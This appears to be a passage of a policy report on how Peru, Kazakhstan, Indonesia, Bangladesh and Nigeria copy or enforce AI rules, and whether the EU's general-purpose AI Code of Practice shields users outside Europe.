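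The EU's testing bodies are also hard to copy. These notified bodies examine some products before sale, but the Act lets providers assess most stand-alone systems themselves, including hiring and credit software. The lack of such bodies in Peru or Kazakhstan therefore matters mainly for medical devices and biometric systems. Kazakhstan uses its existing rules for auditing information systems and adds checks on training data and banned capabilities, neither of which tests whether the system gives good answers.

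Health care shows the limits of this approach. According to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Moves to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026), more than 700 Kazakh health facilities use AI applications. One of these applications, the locally developed Cerebra, has analysed brain scans from over 23,500 patients with suspected strokes. A bill on the safety of medical AI passed its first reading only on 25 November 2026, ten months after the AI law took effect. The government had approved rules on AI in industry in October, according to Время's *В Казахстане утвердили правила применения ИИ на производстве* (2026).

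European regulators and courts will also clarify the Act's vague phrases over time, and the European Commission has already published long guidelines on the banned uses. A Peruvian judge can read these guidelines but is not bound by them, and cannot refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice as judges in EU countries can. As a modest substitute, Peru's secretariat can issue binding opinions on how to interpret the rules, and companies can ask it whether a system counts as prohibited or high-risk.

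The Peruvian decree and the Kazakh law also lack the clauses that give the EU Act its reach abroad. The EU Act covers foreign providers that sell in Europe and requires those with high-risk systems to appoint a representative there. Neither the decree nor the Kazakh law requires a representative, so a regulator in Lima with questions about an American model will mostly have to ask the local clinic or bank that uses it.

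### The EU changes its dates

When Peru published its decree, the EU's main duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Peru gave private companies in health, education, justice, security and finance until 10 September 2026, less than six weeks later. A Peruvian bank could have expected to see European banks comply first, and to buy software that European suppliers had already documented.

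The EU then postponed the duties in its law, partly because the technical standards were not ready, but Peru kept its date. Four days after the deadline for Peru's financial sector, Ramirez Huancayo (2026) confirmed in *Habrá más control a créditos bancarios que se otorguen con IA* that it had passed. Peru's rules on credit scoring therefore apply almost 15 months before the European rules they resemble, which now start in December 2027. Its rules for the labour sector, due in September 2027, will also come first unless they change.

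Kazakhstan has not moved its dates either. Its whole law took effect at once, so it had no later stage to postpone.

Peru's duties on companies are much lighter than the EU's, which reduces the burden of going first. The practical problem is getting information from suppliers. A bank in Lima that buys credit software from a company in Madrid must already record the algorithm's data sources and logic, but the EU Act doesn't require the seller to document them until December 2027. A large bank can require this documentation in the contract, but a small lender may not be able to. Peru does give small firms two years to comply and the smallest firms three.

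Peru could still postpone its dates as the EU did, and more easily, because they are set in a decree that the government can amend without a vote in Congress. One reason to hesitate is that companies that prepared on time would lose out to those that waited. Montezuma (2026), in *Tablero digital 2026*, reports that the government has also asked Congress for powers to legislate on cybersecurity, digital governance and open finance.

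### Few close copies

How much copying there has been depends on what counts. Graham Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, complains that people use "the Brussels effect" loosely, and separates four things:

- EU law that applies directly to companies abroad
- foreign legislatures that imitate EU law
- companies that adopt EU rules worldwide by choice
- EU policies that enter international agreements and standards

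Bradford's de jure effect occurs when legislatures imitate EU law, and Greenleaf's example for AI is Chile. Peru's imitation of EU law is separate from its firms' compliance with that law. A Peruvian firm that sells hiring software in Spain must obey the EU Act whatever Peru's Congress does, so its compliance would not show that Peru's law works.

CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on transatlantic policy, found that few countries had imitated the EU's AI Act. Peru was the notable exception, and only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. The United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore, Switzerland and Japan had all chosen lighter approaches. Norway is adopting the Act itself, but has little choice because it belongs to the EU's single market. CEPA's explanations for the low uptake include the Act's complexity, its arrival before international bodies had agreed on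 much, and the cost of complying before a product earns anything.

The last point is fair, although CEPA overstates it by writing that start-ups must pay auditors, when many can assess themselves.

Events since then mostly support CEPA. Canada's bill had already lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, and Brazil was not on the World Bank's August 2026 list of countries with AI laws. Of the six laws on that list, Kazakhstan's and Viet Nam's are closest in structure to the EU's because both classify systems by risk. South Korea's law uses the EU's terms, but its maximum fine is 30 million won (about €21,000), less than the maximum in Kenya's bill. Japan's law has no penalties, and Taiwan's is mostly a set of principles.

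The AI Act has so far not spread the way the EU's data-protection law did, contrary to some predictions. But CEPA mainly looked at large, rich economies, and the closest imitators since then have been neither. Bradford's remark that governments with few legal drafters find EU texts easy to adapt fits Peru and Kazakhstan better than Canada. Peru and Kazakhstan also adopted the parts that cost least, such as bans on things few local companies do, and left out the expensive checks.

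### The dispute over copying

Starting with a finished text saves work for a government with a small legal staff. Peru did not have to repeat the years of argument behind the EU's bans. Companies may also prefer familiar categories, since a bank that operates in both Madrid and Lima can classify its AI systems once. A borrowed law can be enforced, too. Kenya's Data Protection Act draws heavily on the EU's data protection law, and the High Court found that Worldcoin had breached specific duties in the Act.

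Market access gives countries less reason to copy the EU's AI law than its data-protection law. Under the data-protection law, the European Commission can declare another country's protection adequate, which lets personal data flow there freely. One study found that such decisions raised digital trade by up to 14%. The AI Act has no equivalent, so even if Peru copied every article, its exporters would still have to prove that each high-risk product complies. The law Peru did adopt would not prepare them to do that.

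The 14% figure comes from *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which opposes copying EU law. ITIF is a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, and it usually argues against strict rules for them. It calls the spread of EU digital law "regulatory imperialism" and says it burdens local firms, strains weak regulators and helps Western competitors. It urges countries in the Global South to write flexible rules and cooperate regionally.

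Most of ITIF's evidence concerns data protection, and some of it is poor. ITIF cites a study in which restrictions on data flows cut South Africa's gross output by 9.1% and Indonesia's by 7.8% between 2013 and 2018. But the EU's data-protection law began to apply in May 2018, so it can hardly have caused those losses. ITIF also blames the law for the abandonment of Kenya's open-data portal, though it also lists a lack of resources and unclear responsibilities among the causes.

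ITIF's complaint about Kenya is better founded. The EU supported Kenya's data-protection bill and held it up as a model. Kenya took on the costs of the European approach, but when ITIF wrote, Kenya had not received an adequacy decision, which is the main commercial benefit.

The worry about local firms also applies to some extent to AI, though it is less pressing in Peru because the duties there are light. The firms that must keep the records are in Lima, while most of the companies that built the models are elsewhere. ITIF would conclude that Peru should ask less of its own firms, but one could equally conclude that it should ask more of the developers. That would be difficult because the developers could leave Peru without losing much.

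In a memorandum of 21 February 2025, the White House threatened tariffs on countries whose taxes, fines or regulations it considered unfair to American companies. The memorandum mainly targeted digital taxes and European rules rather than AI laws in particular. But if Peru considered fining an American developer, it would also have to weigh the risk to its exports to the United States.

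## Rules without enforcement in Indonesia, Bangladesh and Nigeria

A government with a few good drafters can copy a law, as Peru and Kazakhstan did, but enforcing it takes more. Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a program built on a foreign company's model, and the program keeps rejecting market traders who would have repaid. To correct this, a regulator needs the legal power to demand the bank's records, staff who can spot the problem in them, and a budget for salaries and court cases. It also needs enough technical access to the model to at least run invented applications through it. If the fault lies in the model, the regulator needs leverage over a foreign developer that may earn very little in the country.

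These five things make up enforcement capacity, but a regulator does not always need all of them. Indonesia could block Grok with only legal powers and some leverage because anyone could see what was wrong with the pictures. The loan program is harder to regulate because the traders and the bank may not know it has a fault.

*The Differentiated Global South*, a Fudan University report (Cai and Guan, 2026), defines capacity more broadly, including computing infrastructure, research, capital and skills as well as regulatory institutions. It identifies infrastructure as the first barrier and reports about 260 data centres in Africa, less than 6% of the number in the United States. Data centres matter a great deal for building AI but less for enforcement, because a regulator can fine a bank without owning one.

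### Indonesia's missing ethics council

Indonesia's 2020 national AI strategy, which runs to 2045, promised an AI ethics council. The council still did not exist in April 2026, according to *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026). Chowdhury and Das also write that in 2024, the year of a major breach at its National Data Centre, Indonesia was rolling out facial recognition for law enforcement "without any legal framework".

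General statutes apply to AI in Indonesia. Gunadi's *Building trust in the algorithm*, an overview from a Jakarta law firm, lists laws on electronic transactions and personal data. Under the first, an AI system may count as an "electronic agent", a definition that Gunadi finds inadequate for systems that act with some autonomy. But Indonesia has no specific law on police facial recognition, so no rule written for the purpose sets how close a match must be before police arrest someone, or who must confirm it. Indonesian courts have not yet ruled on liability for AI.

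Indonesia's AI-specific policies are mostly advisory. In a 2023 ministerial circular, the government asked operators to respect values such as transparency and accountability, and later guidelines include a questionnaire for businesses to assess their own systems.

The government has been trying to go further. In June 2026 the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, stressed the urgency of AI-specific rules, according to Antara News' *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia* (2026). Later that month, Juwita's *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* (2026) reported that the ministry had sent two draft presidential regulations to the State Secretariat, one on AI ethics and one setting out a roadmap for 2026 to 2029. In July the government was still preparing the rules, according to CNN Indonesia's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI* (2026).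 It is unclear whether the president has since signed either draft.

In October, the ministry was still asking platforms to be more open about their use of AI (Antara News, *Indonesia urges platforms to disclose AI, algorithm practices*, 2026). A week later, the deputy minister pressed for robust risk mitigation (Antara News, *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare*, 2026). The ministry would have less need to ask for disclosure if it had a binding rule requiring it.

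Signing the drafts may not be enough. The Jakarta Post's editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) argues that executive orders and decrees alone are insufficient for such a consequential technology. One reason is that only statutes and regional regulations can impose criminal penalties under Indonesian law. A presidential regulation could therefore require ministries to coordinate but not criminalize the misuse of police facial recognition.

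Banks may face firmer rules than other users of AI. Indonesia's Financial Services Authority has issued AI guidance for banks that includes risk categories based on the EU's AI Act. The authority also supervises the banks, so a bank that ignores the guidance will probably have to explain why. Outside banking, the first obstacle to enforcement is inadequate legal powers, and the next would be staff. Heru Sutadi, who heads an Indonesian technology institute, says in Antara News' *Indonesia's AI policies align with global trends, observer says* (2026) that the country still has to strengthen its technical standards, AI audits and talent.

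### Bangladesh's borrowed officials

Bangladesh has a more ambitious plan. Under its national AI policy, released in early 2026, it would have seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems and an independent oversight committee with quasi-judicial (court-like) powers.

Chowdhury and Das doubt that Bangladesh can staff all this. New regulators there start with officials on temporary assignment from other ministries rather than specialists. Chowdhury and Das expect the proposed National Data Governance Authority to open with about a dozen people from the government's information technology division, most of them with no background in machine learning. The EU is also running late, even with around 140 staff in its AI Office.

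Temporary assignment opens an office quickly, and Chowdhury and Das don't blame the officials. But someone who expects to return to the technology division has little reason to spend a year learning to audit a credit model. They also have good reason not to embarrass the division, whose systems the new authority might have to examine. Any who do learn the skill take it with them when they leave. Seven bodies of a dozen people each would need more than 80 such officials.

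Chowdhury and Das would start with one well-funded regulator that has real authority, and limit its work to two or three sectors. They would also train civil servants before the government deploys AI, and connect official databases, which cannot currently exchange data. People in other sectors would wait years for protection, but seven understaffed bodies are unlikely to protect anyone sooner.

This account is a forecast by two people who know the bureaucracy, not a count of current staff, and it dates from April, when the policy was a few months old. Staffing is the part most likely to fail, but the legal powers are also uncertain, because a policy alone cannot authorize a committee to punish a company.

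Chowdhury and Das give no budget for the Bangladeshi bodies, but their figures for Rwanda show how far funding can fall short. Rwanda's AI policy would cost an estimated $76.5 million over five years, and by 2023, the policy's first year, the government had raised $1.2 million, less than 2%. The total may have grown since, but the Responsible AI Office the policy promised had not opened by April 2026.

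### What Nigerian lawyers expect

For Nigeria, there is some research on whether people who work with the law expect it to function. Between February and June 2024, Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić (2026, *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries*) invited about 400 lawyers in a WhatsApp group to answer mostly open questions. All had joined the Nigerian bar between 2005 and 2007, and only 27 (about 7%) replied. In December 2024, the researchers also held a discussion with seven lawyers from finance, insurance, financial technology and multinational companies, whom they had approached at a professional conference.

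The lawyers worried about biased systems, data breaches and weak enforcement. "You cannot regulate what you do not understand," one wrote. A lawyer at a financial technology company said the company relied heavily on AI but had no formal policy on it. Another worked for a multinational whose AI policy came from the foreign parent company and took no account of Nigerian conditions. A third mentioned fraud-detection tools that flag legitimate payments because nobody adapted them to local habits.

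These are opinions from a small group that largely selected itself, and Okoro and colleagues acknowledge that it was mostly corporate and urban. It included no sample of regulators, engineers or civil-society groups. The interviews were conducted through an online form, so nobody could ask follow-up questions. The paper is also careless with quotations, attributing the view that Nigeria is not ready for AI to the insurance lawyer in the text and to the financial technology lawyer in a summary table. The study is decent evidence that some experienced lawyers have little confidence in regulators, but it does not measure what regulators do.

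Nigerian regulators have a better enforcement record than the lawyers' pessimism suggests. Okoro and colleagues mention that the data-protection authority fined a major bank hundreds of thousands of dollars in 2024. A year later, the tribunal upheld the fine against Meta. The regulators can act, even against a large foreign company, when a statute clearly covers the conduct.

AI decisions are less clearly covered. *Ambition Without Architecture* (2026), an allAfrica opinion piece, argues that Nigeria's Data Protection Act governs what happens to data but not what AI systems do with it. This slightly overstates the gap, since the Act gives people some protection against fully automated decisions. But that protection is of little use to a trader who doesn't know that a program rejected her, and a bank can avoid it by having an employee approve each result.

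A Nigerian bill on the digital economy and e-governance would fill part of the gap by putting duties on AI providers and letting a regulator accredit independent auditors. In July 2026, ThisDay ran the headline *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks*, but it is unclear whether the bill has passed since.

Foreign companies also have influence before any rule exists. Chowdhury and Das report that Google committed $2.1 million to developing Nigeria's AI strategy, and that a Google report recommending cloud services, which Google sells, guided the text. Juwita reports that American technology companies were pressuring the Indonesian government as it finished its rules.

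### Where enforcement fails

| | Indonesia | Bangladesh | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Can block services; no specific law on AI or police facial recognition | Planned in a policy | Strong on data and consumer protection, weak on AI decisions |
| Staff | Too few people able to audit AI | About a dozen seconded officials expected at one new authority | Lawyers doubt regulators' technical knowledge |
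| Budget | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Technical access to models | Asks platforms to disclose | None evident | None evident; a bill would accredit auditors |
| Leverage over foreign firms | Has blocked Grok; faces company pressure over new rules | Untested | Has fined Meta, which threatened to leave |
| What fails first | Legal powers | Staff | Legal powers over AI decisions |

The evidence for these entries is uneven, and the entries for Bangladesh come from a single article. Still, each country would need to spend additional money differently. Training auditors would not help Indonesia much until it has rules they can enforce. In Bangladesh, another policy document would only give officials more work that they cannot yet do.

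### Two attempts to measure the gap

Chowdhury and Das cite the AGILE Index 2025, which compares AI governance in 40 countries. High-income countries scored over 40 percentage points higher than middle-income ones on the ability to put regulation into practice. This is a difference in index scores, not in the share of laws enforced. Chowdhury and Das do not explain which indicators produce the gap, and the comparison leaves out the poorest countries, where enforcement is probably weakest.

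The Global Index on Responsible AI 2026 measures whether countries have rules on a list of AI governance topics, called indicators. In Africa, 79.5% of the indicators have no legal framework and only 4.68% have a fully binding one, according to Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026). The remaining 16% or so presumably have partial or non-binding rules. Africa's average score was 21.79 out of 100, against 35 worldwide.

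The 79.5% is a share of indicators, not of countries or people. It also appears to count only rules specific to AI, in which case Nigeria would get little credit for the consumer law it used against Meta. A country could also score well with a statute that nobody enforces. Le360 concludes that African legislation is advancing faster than its implementation. That may be true of the few countries with new laws, but if four-fifths of the indicators have no legal framework, much of the legislation is missing too. According to the index, the gaps are due more to differences in administrative, technical and financial capacity than to a lack of ambition.

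### Mapping twenty jurisdictions

The most detailed count, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. The sample includes richer places as well as Nigeria, Kenya and Peru, but not Indonesia or Bangladesh.

Five researchers searched laws, official guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026 for rules aimed at general-purpose AI on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They counted each relevant section of a document as one provision. An AI model found many of the passages, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the results for every jurisdiction. The team recorded an absence only where a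 full search found nothing.

Of the 382 provisions found in 101 documents, only 85 (22%) were binding. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of the 85, while ten jurisdictions, including Nigeria and Kenya, have none. Nigeria's entry consists only of the pending digital economy bill.

The 22% figure covers documents written with general-purpose AI in mind and leaves out court rulings and most general law. Counting sections also gives a long guideline more weight than a short, strict statute. Schwab and colleagues concede that the EU does well partly because they built their categories from its Act, among other texts. They also found that guidance can bind in practice. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's AI guidance risks losing its licence. Indonesia's banking guidance could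 work the same way.

Binding rules are rarest where regulators would need technical access. Of 136 provisions on testing and verification, six are in binding law. Most of the 136 leave testing to the organisation that builds or uses the system. Schwab and colleagues write in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but their detailed findings include one exception, Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. Suk-Ho Bang, a Korean lawyer writing in the same legal round-up as Gunadi, notes that South Korea has postponed its penalties for a year and does not generally require checks before release. The exception is therefore weak for now.

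Money alone does not solve the enforcement problem. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that can evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute has skilled staff and tests the most advanced models, but it lacks legal power and can test only those that companies choose to submit. Bangladesh plans to create legal powers but lacks the technical skill to evaluate AI.

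Not everyone agrees that every country needs rules for model developers. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that countries without a frontier developer should concentrate on how people use AI. His advice is sensible for the bank that rejects traders, because a Nigerian regulator can order the bank to stop using the program whether or not the developer cooperates. It works less well for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice directly to users, because there is no local business for the regulator to act against.

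### Incident reports in borrowed channels

Regulators can also learn about faults through mandatory reporting. Schwab and colleagues identify four elements that make a reporting duty enforceable: a body that receives the report, an event that triggers it, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. Of the 27 provisions they found on reporting serious AI incidents, 19 have no consequence and only three have both a deadline and a consequence. Eight jurisdictions, including Nigeria and Peru, have no reporting duty at all, and outside the EU, no provider has a binding one.

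Several governments collect AI incident reports through systems they built for other purposes. India uses its system for reporting cyberattacks, which has a six-hour deadline, and South Korea uses one for reporting failures at financial companies. This helps because the regulator already knows the firms, which are familiar with the reporting form. For a country that can spare only a dozen officials, it is probably the only realistic way to start.

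If Nigeria relied on its existing reporting channels, the old triggers would still apply, and the loan program described earlier could reject sound applicants for years without anyone having to report it. The program leaks no data, so there is no breach to report to the data-protection authority. It never crashes, so there is no outage to report to the central bank. Nobody has stolen anything, so there is no suspicious transaction to report either.

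A government can fix this by keeping its existing reporting channel and changing what prompts a report. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority asks financial firms to report suspicions that arise from the use of deepfakes or generative AI, which makes those reports easy to find later. A central bank could ask lenders to report any unexplained jump in loan rejections after a software change. Lenders would need to monitor their rejections, but they have the data.

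Under every duty in the sample, an organisation reports on its own systems, and no body is responsible for combining the reports. A pattern across organisations can therefore go unnoticed even when each report is good. For example, if the same model gave bad advice in clinics in ten countries, each clinic might see only one odd case.

### Why incident databases probably undercount

Without official reports, researchers turn to public collections. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents worldwide in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and an OECD monitor also shows a sharp rise. Both rely heavily on news coverage, so they count harms that somebody noticed, traced to AI and published. The increase could reflect more harm, wider use of AI or more journalists covering the subject.

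Each of those steps is less likely in a country with weak enforcement. A rejected applicant in Dhaka may not know that software was involved, and a regulator without technical staff may attribute the complaint to bad service. No company has to report the fault. A database that relies mainly on English-language sources may miss coverage in a local Bangla newspaper.

No study seems to have measured the shortfall directly, but there is some indirect evidence for it. It took journalists and civil-society groups to find the thousands of people who, like the widow, had wrongly lost subsidised grain. In Kenya, the doctors who reviewed the first version of AI Consult found over a hundred cases of potentially harmful advice but no patient who had come to harm, so most of those cases would not qualify as incidents. The flaws were found because researchers went through the records, and most clinics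 that use AI have no researchers.

Incident databases surely miss failures in rich countries too, but it is unclear how much larger the gap is elsewhere. Researchers could estimate the difference by auditing similar tools in, say, Britain and Bangladesh and checking how many of the serious failures they found had reached a database. The countries that set the global safety floor often have the fewest records, and until someone does such an audit, a short list of incidents in Bangladesh is no evidence that AI is safer there.

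## Whether the EU's code for general-purpose AI protects users elsewhere

The European Commission's AI Office can make OpenAI open a model to inspectors, which no Nigerian authority can do. Since 2 August 2026, the office has had the power to demand access to general-purpose models and to take them off the European market. If people in Nigeria use the same model as people in Europe, the AI Office might protect both.

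### What the Code asks of developers

The AI Act describes its duties for providers of general-purpose models in broad terms. Providers of the most capable models must, for example, assess and reduce "systemic risks". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary manual for meeting those duties. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) explains that the European standards bodies could have taken years to write technical standards, so 13 independent experts drafted the Code in eleven months, with comments from more than 1,000 participants. Prović works at the AI Office and so knows the Code well, but is not a neutral judge of it.

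Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to nearly all general-purpose models. Providers are expected to document each model on a standard form under the transparency chapter, and to have a policy on respecting authors' objections to the use of their work in training under the copyright chapter. The copyright chapter covers only models that a signatory places "on the Union market", according to the text reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit.

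The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who drafted the chapter expected it to cover 5 to 15 companies.

Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the rules OpenAI would have to follow for a new model of this kind. OpenAI first needs a written framework that sorts risks into tiers, describes the safeguards for each tier and estimates when its models will reach the next one. It must confirm this framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Then it identifies the model's systemic risks, and it must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. OpenAI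 analyses each risk, partly by testing the model, and compares the results with its tiers. If a risk is too high, it adds safeguards and starts the assessment again. It reports all this to the AI Office, and after release it keeps monitoring the model and reports serious incidents.

A model could recommend the wrong cream for the shopkeeper's rash and still pass every test in the safety chapter, because bad medical advice to one person is not a systemic risk.

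The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that Meta had declined to sign and that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out that the AI Act still binds companies that do not sign, so they have to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

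The duties also apply later to older models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), models released since 2 August 2025 must comply from the start, while those already on the market by then have until August 2027. The older models include GPT-4o, which Penda's clinical officers in Nairobi relied on during the trial.

### Dialogues before fines

According to the American law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office gained new powers in August. It can request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require the provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

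The European Commission has been in no hurry to use its enforcement powers. Its document *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. The AI Office has held these talks with developers since August 2025, and the Commission wrote that in this respect "nothing changes in August", except that the talks might intensify. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported just before the start date that the office would probably begin with safety and security problems common to all providers.

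The Commission's explanation, still online in September 2026, mentions no formal order or fine against any developer, and it is unclear whether the AI Office has issued one since. Outsiders might not notice if the office's talks with a company succeeded, because it must keep much of what companies send it confidential.

Users in Nigeria could benefit more from the EU AI Office's talks with a developer than from its penalties. If the office persuades OpenAI to fix a dangerous weakness before releasing a model, the fix may reach every user. A fine goes to the EU, and an order to withdraw a model from the European market would leave it on sale in Nigeria.

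### One version or two

Whether the fix reaches Lagos depends largely on cost. A developer that follows EU rules in Europe can sell the same version everywhere or make a laxer one for other markets. Call the cost of making and maintaining a second version S. The laxer version may bring in extra sales, R, because it refuses fewer requests, and may save some compliance costs, C. The developer does better with one worldwide version if:

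S > R + C

The numbers in this table are invented, in millions of dollars a year.

| What would differ outside Europe | S | R | C | R + C | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 60 | 15 | 5 | 20 | One model for everyone |
| A filter on the model's answers | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | The filter only in Europe |
| Documents and reports | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 | Full documents only in Europe |

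To offer the shopkeeper in Lagos a different model from the European one, the developer would have to train its safety behaviour separately, test both versions and fix many faults twice. It would spend 60 to gain 20, so it provides the European model instead.

Unlike the model, the documents stay in Europe. The developer has already written the reports for Brussels, but giving them to every other government would mean adapting them, answering more regulators' questions and exposing trade secrets to more people. By sharing them only with Brussels, the developer spends 1 to save 8, so Nigeria gets the same model as Europe but not the reports.

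S may also be lower than it looks. Nobody would train a frontier model from scratch for Nigeria, but adjusting a finished model's safeguards costs much less. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it said they shared the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations in those fields have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic separates them by type of customer, not by country, but a company that can do one can probably do the other. If S fell from 60 to 10 in the table, the developer would split the model too.

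A developer would still have little reason to do this for the Code's four compulsory risks, because few paying customers want help with a nerve agent and one scandal could cost more than all of them would spend. R is therefore close to zero or negative. Some people will pay for sexualised pictures, however, and xAI was willing to block those by location.

### Can a developer split compliance by market?

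In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) considers a company preparing its first report under the Code, which it could write for Europe alone or make usable by regulators elsewhere. Christoph thinks Europe's influence depends on making the second option cheaper. This applies most directly to countries that import AI, Christoph thinks, since countries with AI industries may prefer to develop their own checks.

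Christoph wanted the AI Office to publish a standard summary for test results before August. It would record which version of the model the testers had, how much access they got, how they tried to draw out dangerous abilities and which hazards they covered. Regulators in Canberra or Nairobi could read the summary and decide whether to accept the tests without repeating them, as Kenya already does with some medical products.

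By April, Christoph was more pessimistic. Schwab and colleagues summarise the later argument, which contrasts AI with data protection. When the EU's data-protection law took effect, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and it then made no sense to keep weaker ones for other countries. An AI developer, however, can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the risk assessments and disclosures. Two tiers of paperwork are cheap because the developer has already paid for the model, which is the expensive part.

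Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. Rules on them may eventually require changes to the model itself, and European requirements could then shape the models that users everywhere get, if the EU specifies those requirements early enough.

Iradukunda (2025), also summarised by Schwab and colleagues, argues that the Code is already the worldwide baseline for every company that signs it, because its safety measures apply to models, not to the products built on them, and adapting a model for each market would cost too much.

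These two positions are closer than they sound, because Christoph's exception is Iradukunda's main case. They differ on how much of the Code changes the model itself. As Iradukunda says, the safety chapter applies to models and not to finished AI systems, but it leaves developers considerable choice of safeguards. For example, OpenAI could reduce a risk by training the model to refuse, which would probably work in Lagos too, or by filtering requests, which it could do for Europeans alone.

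Some of the Code's measures are hard to limit to the EU. Signatories have to protect their models' weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) from theft. This protection only makes sense worldwide, because somebody who stole the weights could run the model anywhere without the developer's safeguards. Testing is nearly as hard to limit, because if OpenAI finds that a model can help design a pathogen, it knows this about the version in Nigeria as well.

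The weak point for users outside the EU is timing, because a developer must finish the full assessment before putting the model on the European market but could release it in other countries first. The Act also defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market, so a developer could treat a danger confined to East Africa as outside its duties.

Iradukunda suggests that governments elsewhere could use the Code themselves. Kenya, for example, could keep a database of serious AI incidents, sorted by the Code's categories of harm, and share it with the AI Office, which can order a developer to act. Kenya and the EU already belong to an international network of public bodies that evaluate advanced AI, but Kenya has yet to set up the incident-reporting channel that its national strategy promises. Iradukunda also warns that the better-resourced partner tends to set the agenda in such arrangements.

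### Leicht's doubts about enforcement

Anton Leicht accepts much of Iradukunda's reasoning about cost. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), he argues that developers cannot feasibly make completely separate AI products for Europe, so European conditions for selling a model amount to rules on how to develop it. He calls the safety chapter a very effective tool.

His objection is political. He argues that if a rule became really burdensome, a frontier developer could use its economic weight and enlist the US government to get around it. He thinks the EU's data-protection law spread because few politicians were paying attention when officials negotiated it. AI, by contrast, now gets attention at the highest level, and the US government watches closely who regulates its technology companies.

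Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. Prović notes that the US government's AI standards centre has a mission to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies", and that developers had threatened to delay products in Europe.

The AI Office may also be understaffed. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Iradukunda thinks developers might end up leading the Code's implementation themselves.

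The evidence so far is inconclusive. Nearly all the large Western developers signed, and when the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, it kept its powers over general-purpose models on schedule. But signing required little change from companies that already had similar safety policies. Leicht's prediction concerns what happens when the AI Office demands expensive changes, and there is no public sign that it has done so.

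Even without fines, the AI Office now receives reports that no government could previously demand, which may be the Code's main benefit. Leicht considers this argument but thinks the gain over a Californian law is probably small.

### California's frontier law

The law he means is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which the governor signed in September 2025. Schwab and colleagues describe it as the first US state statute directed at developers of frontier models. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts its main duties on developers with large revenues. They have to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The law also protects whistleblowers. The Code refers only to the EU's whistleblower directive, which Prović thinks probably would not protect employees in the United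 States.

SB 53 is unusually useful to people in importing jurisdictions for two reasons. Its duties attach to the developer rather than to sales in California, so they still apply when a model's customers are in Nigeria. A Nigerian official can also read the published documents, whereas the detailed reports under the Code go to the AI Office.

If California requires much of the same safety work, a developer also saves less by making a laxer version for other countries. In the invented example, C might fall from 5 to 2 for the model itself, which slightly strengthens the case for a single version.

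The political obstacle that worries Leicht is also smaller for California, because it is regulating companies on its own territory. But its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would matter little to a company that the EU could fine 3% of its turnover.

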